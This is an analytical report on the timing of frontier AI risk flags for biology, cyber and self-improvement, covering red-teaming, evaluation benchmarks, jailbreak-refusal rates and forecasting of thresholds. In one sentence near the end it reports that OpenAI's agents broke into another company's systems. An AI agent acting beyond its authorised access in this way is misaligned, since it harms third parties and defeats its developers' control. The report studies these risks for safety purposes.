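Expert testing began earlier for biological risk than for cyber or autonomy. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how the company chose biological risk as a test project and spent more than 150 hours over six months examining its model with leading biosecurity experts. They worked out which information would be dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it, and how accurate it would need to be. Anthropic said that governments already knew the field well, which made it easier to find partners.

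Anthropic warned in July 2023 that biological risks from AI might materialise within two to three years, and it flagged Claude Opus 4 for these risks just under two years later. The forecast looks accurate, but Anthropic also decided when to raise the flag, so the flag doesn't independently confirm the forecast.

Governments had been trying to control biological weapons for a century. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) traces these efforts back to the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Despite this history, developers still lacked a good way to measure how much a chatbot adds to the risk. The paper calls for more precise accounts of how AI would increase the risk, and for experiments with proper controls and realistic conditions.

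Biological flags came first partly because biologists had written plenty of test questions. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google's. The three most common were the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench (which covers general laboratory research) and WMDP (which covers hazardous knowledge).

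Cyber also had plenty of tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of what AI companies test for, lists 58 hacking challenges in five categories for Anthropic. The company also used three simulated networks and 39 challenges from a public collection called Cybench. METR had been testing for autonomous replication since 2023. The arrival of tests alone therefore does not explain why cyber and autonomy flags came so much later than biological ones, or why Google's cyber alert came before its biological one.

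Anthropic never raised a cyber flag because it had no cyber threshold. That doesn't explain the order at OpenAI, which had both biological and cyber thresholds from 2023.

The difficulty of interpreting high test scores may have mattered more. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a biology question set is reassuring, but that a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out much of the real work. They conclude that the tests were not strong evidence that amateurs could make weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in switching on its safeguards.

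A study in a real laboratory would have been the obvious next step, but such a study takes months, and a company can't easily run one before every release. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that laboratory studies would be the strongest evidence, but argues that tests of the model alone are still useful as weaker evidence.

In cyber, a company can make the test harder, as Google did before deciding that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level. So when models outgrew a test, developers tended to raise a flag in biology but improve the test in cyber. No company has given this as its reason, but it fits the lower-tier record better than the existence of tests does.

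### Practice with checkable answers

None of this explains why cyber overtook biology at the upper tier. One possibility is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the model's attempts quickly and cheaply. A computer can check whether an attack on a program worked. In ExploitGym, one of the tests OpenAI used for Astra, a model has to run its own code on a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text generated for that attempt. A developer could set a model thousands of similar exercises and score them automatically. By contrast, somebody has to grow cells to find out whether an altered virus works.

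No developer is known to have given this reason for the order, so it too is an inference. OpenAI says it trains its models with reinforcement learning, but does not say how much of Astra's training involved hacking or programming.

The differences between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fit this explanation. Besides improving at writing exploits, Astra solved 99.2 percent of a set of tasks that require working out what a program does without seeing its source code, given four attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7 percent and wrote about four times as much. Astra was slightly worse at designing DNA sequences. Its designs beat those of a standard tool 11 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison is weak because OpenAI has since retired the DNA test as unreliable.

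Astra did improve at one kind of biology task, rebuilding published AI models for biological research. This improvement also supports the explanation, because the task is mainly programming and a computer can check whether the result works.

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with new reinforcement learning methods that used problem-solving and theorem-proving data, which often have checkable answers. Deep Think then set off Google's biology alert, but outside testers saw little change in its cyber skills. Better reasoning can evidently help a model answer biology questions. But Google also had experts examine Deep Think more closely than usual, which may partly explain the alert.

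OpenAI's newer biology tests also have numerical answers that a computer can score in moments, but getting more of those answers is difficult. One test uses laboratory measurements of 411 small changes to a single human protein. The explanation is therefore more convincing if it concerns how easily more feedback can be produced, and not just whether an answer can be checked.

Much of AI research is also programming, so models should have improved quickly at it, and METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests they did. But OpenAI did not flag self-improvement until 75 days after it released Astra as a Critical cyber model. The delay would make sense if the remaining obstacles were choosing good questions and judging ideas, which are hard to score automatically.

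### Which explanations can hold together

The most plausible explanation for why biological flags came first at the lower tier is that models learned enough biology to pass the written tests, developers had no quick way to make those tests harder, and the possible harm was too great to wait for a laboratory study. A model that only gives advice could be dangerous because a person can do the rest of the work. This sharing of work makes the explanation more plausible, but it doesn't predict the order by itself.

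Google's early cyber alert is compatible with this. The alert depends on both how good models already are and how fast Google DeepMind expects them to improve before its next round of tests. It did not require the same safeguards as Anthropic's flag, so Google had less need to weigh how bad an attack would be.

Of the five explanations, only readily available feedback clearly predicts a reversal at the upper tier. This is limited evidence for it, because it is easy to fit an explanation to a known result. The reversal may also be partly due to dangerous abilities being easier to demonstrate safely in cyber than in biology.

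### Findings that would separate them

The most useful missing evidence is a trial with novice hackers. Researchers could give half of a group of novices the unfiltered models of mid-2025 and ask everyone to break into practice networks. If the models helped them much more than they helped novices in the laboratory, biology probably came first because developers were more cautious about it. If the models helped as little as they did in the laboratory, the difficulty of long tasks would look more important. The result would also matter for policy, since the Frontier Model Forum reports that most cyber thresholds focus on people with limited skills.

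A larger laboratory trial could test whether novices are held back mainly by a lack of knowledge or a lack of physical skill. One group of novices would receive complete instructions written by experts, and a group of experienced technicians would follow the model's instructions. The main obstacle would be knowledge if the novices succeeded, and skill if only the technicians did.

By a standard approximation, such a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6 percent completion rate on the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish those tasks, according to Hong and colleagues, but the actual rates were far lower.

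Anthropic could test the caution explanation without a new experiment. According to its Claude Opus 4 system card, quoted by Ho and Berg, the company's best estimates of real-world uplift came from a probabilistic model. If Anthropic and OpenAI published how likely they thought it was that each flagged model had reached its threshold, outsiders could see whether the companies accepted a lower probability in biology than in cyber.

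Only a developer could test the effect of training properly. It could give one copy of a model extra practice on software flaws and another copy the same amount of practice on harmless experiments in an automated laboratory, then compare how much each improved in its own field. If the second copy improved as much as the first, a shortage of feedback would be the likely reason that biology fell behind.

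## What the observed gaps can say about later thresholds

No one is known to have run these experiments, so anyone planning for later thresholds has to rely mainly on the flags already raised. OpenAI has two upper-tier levels left to reach, Critical in biology and Critical in AI self-improvement. If its past flags had come at regular intervals, those intervals would suggest dates for both.

### The gaps in days

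OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology on 17 July 2025, and first treated one as High in cyber 203 days later, on 5 February 2026. It announced that Astra was Critical in cyber on 1 September 2026, 208 days after the first High flag in cyber.

| Developer | First event | Second event | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology High, 17 July 2025 | Cyber High, 5 February 2026 | 203 days |
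| OpenAI | Cyber High, 5 February 2026 | Cyber Critical, 1 September 2026 | 208 days |
| OpenAI | Cyber High, 5 February 2026 | Self-improvement High, 17 November 2026 | 285 days |
| Anthropic | ASL-3 safeguards for biology, May 2025 | Restricted release of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About ten and a half months |
| Google | Biology alert, 1 August 2025 | Cyber alert, between 16 April and 9 May 2025 | Minus 84 to minus 107 days |

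The first two gaps differ by only five days, but this similarity depends largely on which dates are used. OpenAI's February flag was precautionary, while its September flag was a firm finding. OpenAI had already concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and counting to that date instead shortens the second gap to 182 days.

A different decision about one borderline model could have changed the gaps much more. GPT-5.2-Codex, released on 18 December 2025, scored only three points below its successor on the test OpenAI used for consistency. If OpenAI had treated GPT-5.2-Codex as High, the gaps would have been 154 and 257 days.

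The other companies' gaps don't follow the same pattern. Anthropic's ends with a decision to restrict a model rather than a formal flag. Google's is negative because its cyber alert came first.

### Testing equal spacing

The simplest rule would be that each new domain reaches High 203 days after the previous one. Counted from 5 February 2026, this rule gives 27 August for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released Astra a week later and rated it below High in that category. The High rating came with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 82 days after the predicted date, so the gap was 40 percent longer than 203 days.

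One miss rules out exactly equal spacing, which few people would have expected. It doesn't rule out a looser regularity, since a prediction based on a single earlier gap was wrong by less than three months. It also doesn't show that self-improvement is inherently slower than cyber, because OpenAI can only rate a model it has built and tested, and it had paused some of its training that summer.

If the rule covers flags of any kind, it errs in the opposite direction. A gap of about 205 days between consecutive flags would have put the one after Astra's Critical rating in late March 2027, but it came after 77 days, about four months early.

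The rule does worst on the step from High to Critical, the step that matters for both remaining thresholds. Cyber took 208 days to go from High to Critical. The same interval would have put biology at Critical on 10 February 2026, but OpenAI had still not announced this by 5 December, almost 300 days later. The rule predicts that self-improvement will reach Critical in mid-June 2027, but its failure in biology leaves little reason to trust that date.

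### How wide an honest interval is

A simple estimate shows how little these few dates can establish. Suppose that flags arrive at random, at a constant average rate. If n past gaps add up to S days, the chance that the next gap will last longer than t days is:

(S / (S + t))^n

OpenAI's four flags, from biology High to self-improvement High, are separated by gaps of 203, 208 and 77 days, so n is 3 and S is 488. The formula gives an even chance that the next gap will be longer than 127 days, a 10 percent chance that it will be shorter than 17 days, and a 10 percent chance that it will be longer than 563 days. An 80 percent interval for OpenAI's next flag therefore runs from early December 2026 to early June 2028.

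Assuming that gaps cluster around a typical length gives a much narrower but misleading range. In September 2026, when the only gaps were 203 and 208 days, the standard formula for normally distributed data would have given an 80 percent interval of 192 to 219 days, and the random-arrival formula 22 to 889 days. The next gap was 77 days, well outside the first range. It was inside the second, but almost any gap would have been.

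Even the wide interval is probably too narrow. The formula assumes a constant rate, but AI progress has been speeding up. It also assumes an unlimited number of thresholds, while OpenAI has only two left in the categories it tracks.

A forecaster can't make up for the shortage of data by adding Anthropic's and Google's flags. The flags aren't independent, because the companies use similar training methods and some of the same outside tests. Flags also tend to follow product schedules. Three of OpenAI's four came on the day it released a model, and if a capability had appeared between releases, its public rating would have come later.

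Thresholds that no model has reached cause a further problem, which statisticians call censoring. The only completed step from High to Critical took 208 days, but that figure leaves out the domains where models have reached High but not Critical. By 5 December 2026, OpenAI's models had been High in biology for 506 days and in self-improvement for 18. Under the same random-arrival assumption, the estimated average wait is the total waiting time divided by the number of completed steps, or (208 + 506 + 18) / 1 = 732 days. This is three and a half times as long as the 208-day figure, but it is still based on only one completed step.

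Threshold definitions also change. OpenAI has retired two of the tests behind its first High cyber rating because models had become too capable for them, and it is considering retiring two of its four tests for High in biology. A gap measured in 2025 and one measured in 2027 may therefore not end at comparable levels of ability.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has an advantage over the dates of flags because it can be measured many times between them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in the original data. Early in 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* noted that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and it described its author's forecasts from a month earlier as much too conservative. By November the best model's horizon was about a working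 week, roughly twice what the old trend implied.

A trend that had held for six years therefore gave the right direction but too slow a pace. The measurements are also less certain than a smooth curve suggests. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. METR publishes some results well after a model's release and skips some models.

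A related forecast, based on data up to April 2026, failed sooner. Researchers had predicted how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that they thought this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 (their median forecast) and expected it to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for Astra, released five months after their data ended, was 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is uncertain because Astra nearly reached the maximum score on their tests, but even their lowest plausible value, eight minutes, exceeded the median forecast for 2028.

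To predict the date of a flag from a horizon, a forecaster also has to guess what horizon the threshold requires. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement doesn't specify one. Suppose it required models to complete tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, models would need just over two doublings. They would get there around April 2027 at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, or around November 2027 at the old rate of one every seven months. Most of the uncertainty comes from the assumption of a month, which could easily be too short, or irrelevant if the real obstacle is choosing good research questions.

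### Test scores and the developer's own warnings

Test scores are more directly connected to flags because developers use them to decide when to raise one. OpenAI raised its first High cyber flag when a model passed all three of the company's warning scores. An outsider following those scores in December 2025 could have seen that consistency was the last obstacle. But OpenAI had revised or enlarged its cyber tests several times since April 2025, so a trend line through its published results would have combined scores from different versions of the tests.

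OpenAI's warnings were useful over short periods. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of High in biology, and it flagged one as High less than five months later. In November 2025, it expected to reach High in cyber "in the near future", and did so within three months. These are only two cases, and OpenAI itself decided when its warnings had come true.

These scores can't be used to estimate when a model will reach the Critical threshold in biology. On the test about changes to a human protein, two more gains the size of Astra's would reach OpenAI's line. But a second version of Astra, trained not to refuse requests, scored 0.35 compared with the first version's 0.40, a difference half as large as the gain between generations. On the virus-shell test, the score hardly changed, so extending the trend would never reach the line.

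The self-improvement scores were harder for outsiders to use. OpenAI said that Astra's 78 percent on research debugging was below its High threshold, but did not say what the threshold was. Readers of the September system card could not tell that the next flag was only 75 days away.

### OpenAI's plan for automated researchers

OpenAI's own targets may be a better guide to later thresholds than any extrapolation from the observed gaps. In October 2025 the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to Harvey (2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

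OpenAI says it met the first target on time. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) described this as three days of research output, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

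OpenAI rated Astra below High in self-improvement three days before announcing its intern, so meeting the target was not the same as reaching the threshold. The High flag followed ten weeks later. The target, set about eleven months ahead, was therefore fairly close to the timing of the flag, closer than the equal-spacing rule came for biology's step to Critical. This is partly because OpenAI was working towards the target and could move staff and computing power to meet it. OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

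The second target is now March 2028, 16 months after the High flag. Kahn says the planned system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. That could still fall short of Critical, which requires a superhuman research scientist or a sustained fivefold increase in the pace of progress. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* is more modest, saying that AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research by then, alongside its researchers.

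### How forecasters have done

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey in which 421 people predicted whether OpenAI's risk ratings would rise by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. The median forecast was a 30 percent chance that biology would move from Medium to High and a 40 percent chance that persuasion would, which put the two in the wrong order. The respondents did better on cyber and autonomy. They gave each more than an even chance of moving from Low to Medium, and both did within two months.

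For the three questions that could be settled, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering "50 percent" every time. Three questions are too few to judge this group's skill, but the results give no sign that it could predict flags.

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biology, and that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the definition of High. This goes further than OpenAI's rating, which was precautionary. The forecasters may instead have correctly doubted that models could do much for novices but misjudged how cautious OpenAI would be.

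Specialists made a larger mistake about biology tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Most didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025.

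The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached that score. The experts made these estimates before anyone had tested how much models help novices in a laboratory, so they don't show that the risk is now 1.5 percent.

When researchers ran that trial, forecasters erred in the other direction, overestimating how many novices would succeed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results. The median virologist expected 40 percent of novices with AI to finish the core tasks and the median superforecaster expected 16 percent, but only 5.2 percent did. After seeing the results, the group gave a median forecast of 7 percent success for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11 percent with 2030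 models.

In a wider comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that events leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

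| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology rating reaches High by end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 30% chance | Flagged in July 2025 |
| Best score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, in 2025 (Epoch AI) | 62% | 82% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on written questions (Forecasting Research Institute) | Mostly after 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Novices with AI who finish core laboratory tasks (Parry and colleagues) | 27% | 5.2% |
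| METR's horizon at 80% success reaches three hours (Todd) | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| OpenAI has an automated research intern (Harvey) | September 2026 | September 2026, by OpenAI's own measure |

If Todd's rule held for the 18 months between September 2026 and March 2028, OpenAI's automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. But the rule is about short forecasts, and this one extends well beyond the period Todd checked. OpenAI also met its previous target on time. Todd mostly scored forecasts about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, so the results are weak evidence of when a developer will flag a model as nearing a threshold.

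Forecasters have underestimated how quickly test scores would rise, and in the one laboratory trial they overestimated the practical benefit. A flag that depends on written tests may therefore come sooner than most expect, while a demonstration with real people and materials may take longer. This makes biology especially hard to forecast, because OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns a real pathogen but its tests for that threshold are designed to be scored by computer.

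### Whether the gaps leave enough time

If models reach thresholds one at a time, a developer can build safeguards for the first and reuse them for the next. Developers have done this to some extent. Anthropic had its ASL-3 protections ready before it knew whether a model needed them. OpenAI now screens cyber conversations with the same two-stage process it uses for biology, and it strengthened its cyber protections with each release between February and September 2026. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

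The opposing view is that the gaps are shorter than the time needed to prepare safeguards. The Hugging Face incident supports this view, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during the 208 days between High and Critical. OpenAI then had 26 days between first suspecting that Astra was Critical and confirming it. It judged its improved safeguards sufficient by the end of that period, but this was its own assessment of upgrades to protections it already had.

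Slowing work on one model may also gain less time than it seems to. After OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, the computing power used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved much of it to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the reduction. Safety staff gained time to work on Astra, but the company's overall research hardly slowed.

Which view is right depends on the safeguard. Filters against misuse carry over well from one domain to another, and for these it has helped that domains were flagged at different times. In biology, more than 16 months have passed since OpenAI's High rating without a Critical one, and the company has used some of that time to plan for a possible Critical rating.

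OpenAI wrote in September that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called at the same time for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. No safeguard from biology or cyber makes self-improvement safe, so a long gap would help only if researchers used it to find a solution.

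Some protections are also outside a developer's control. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic would be 1.25 percent. They thought it would fall to 0.4 percent if companies made their models harder to trick and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A company can improve its own filters in weeks, but a gap of about 200 days may not be long enough for a legislature to pass a screening law.
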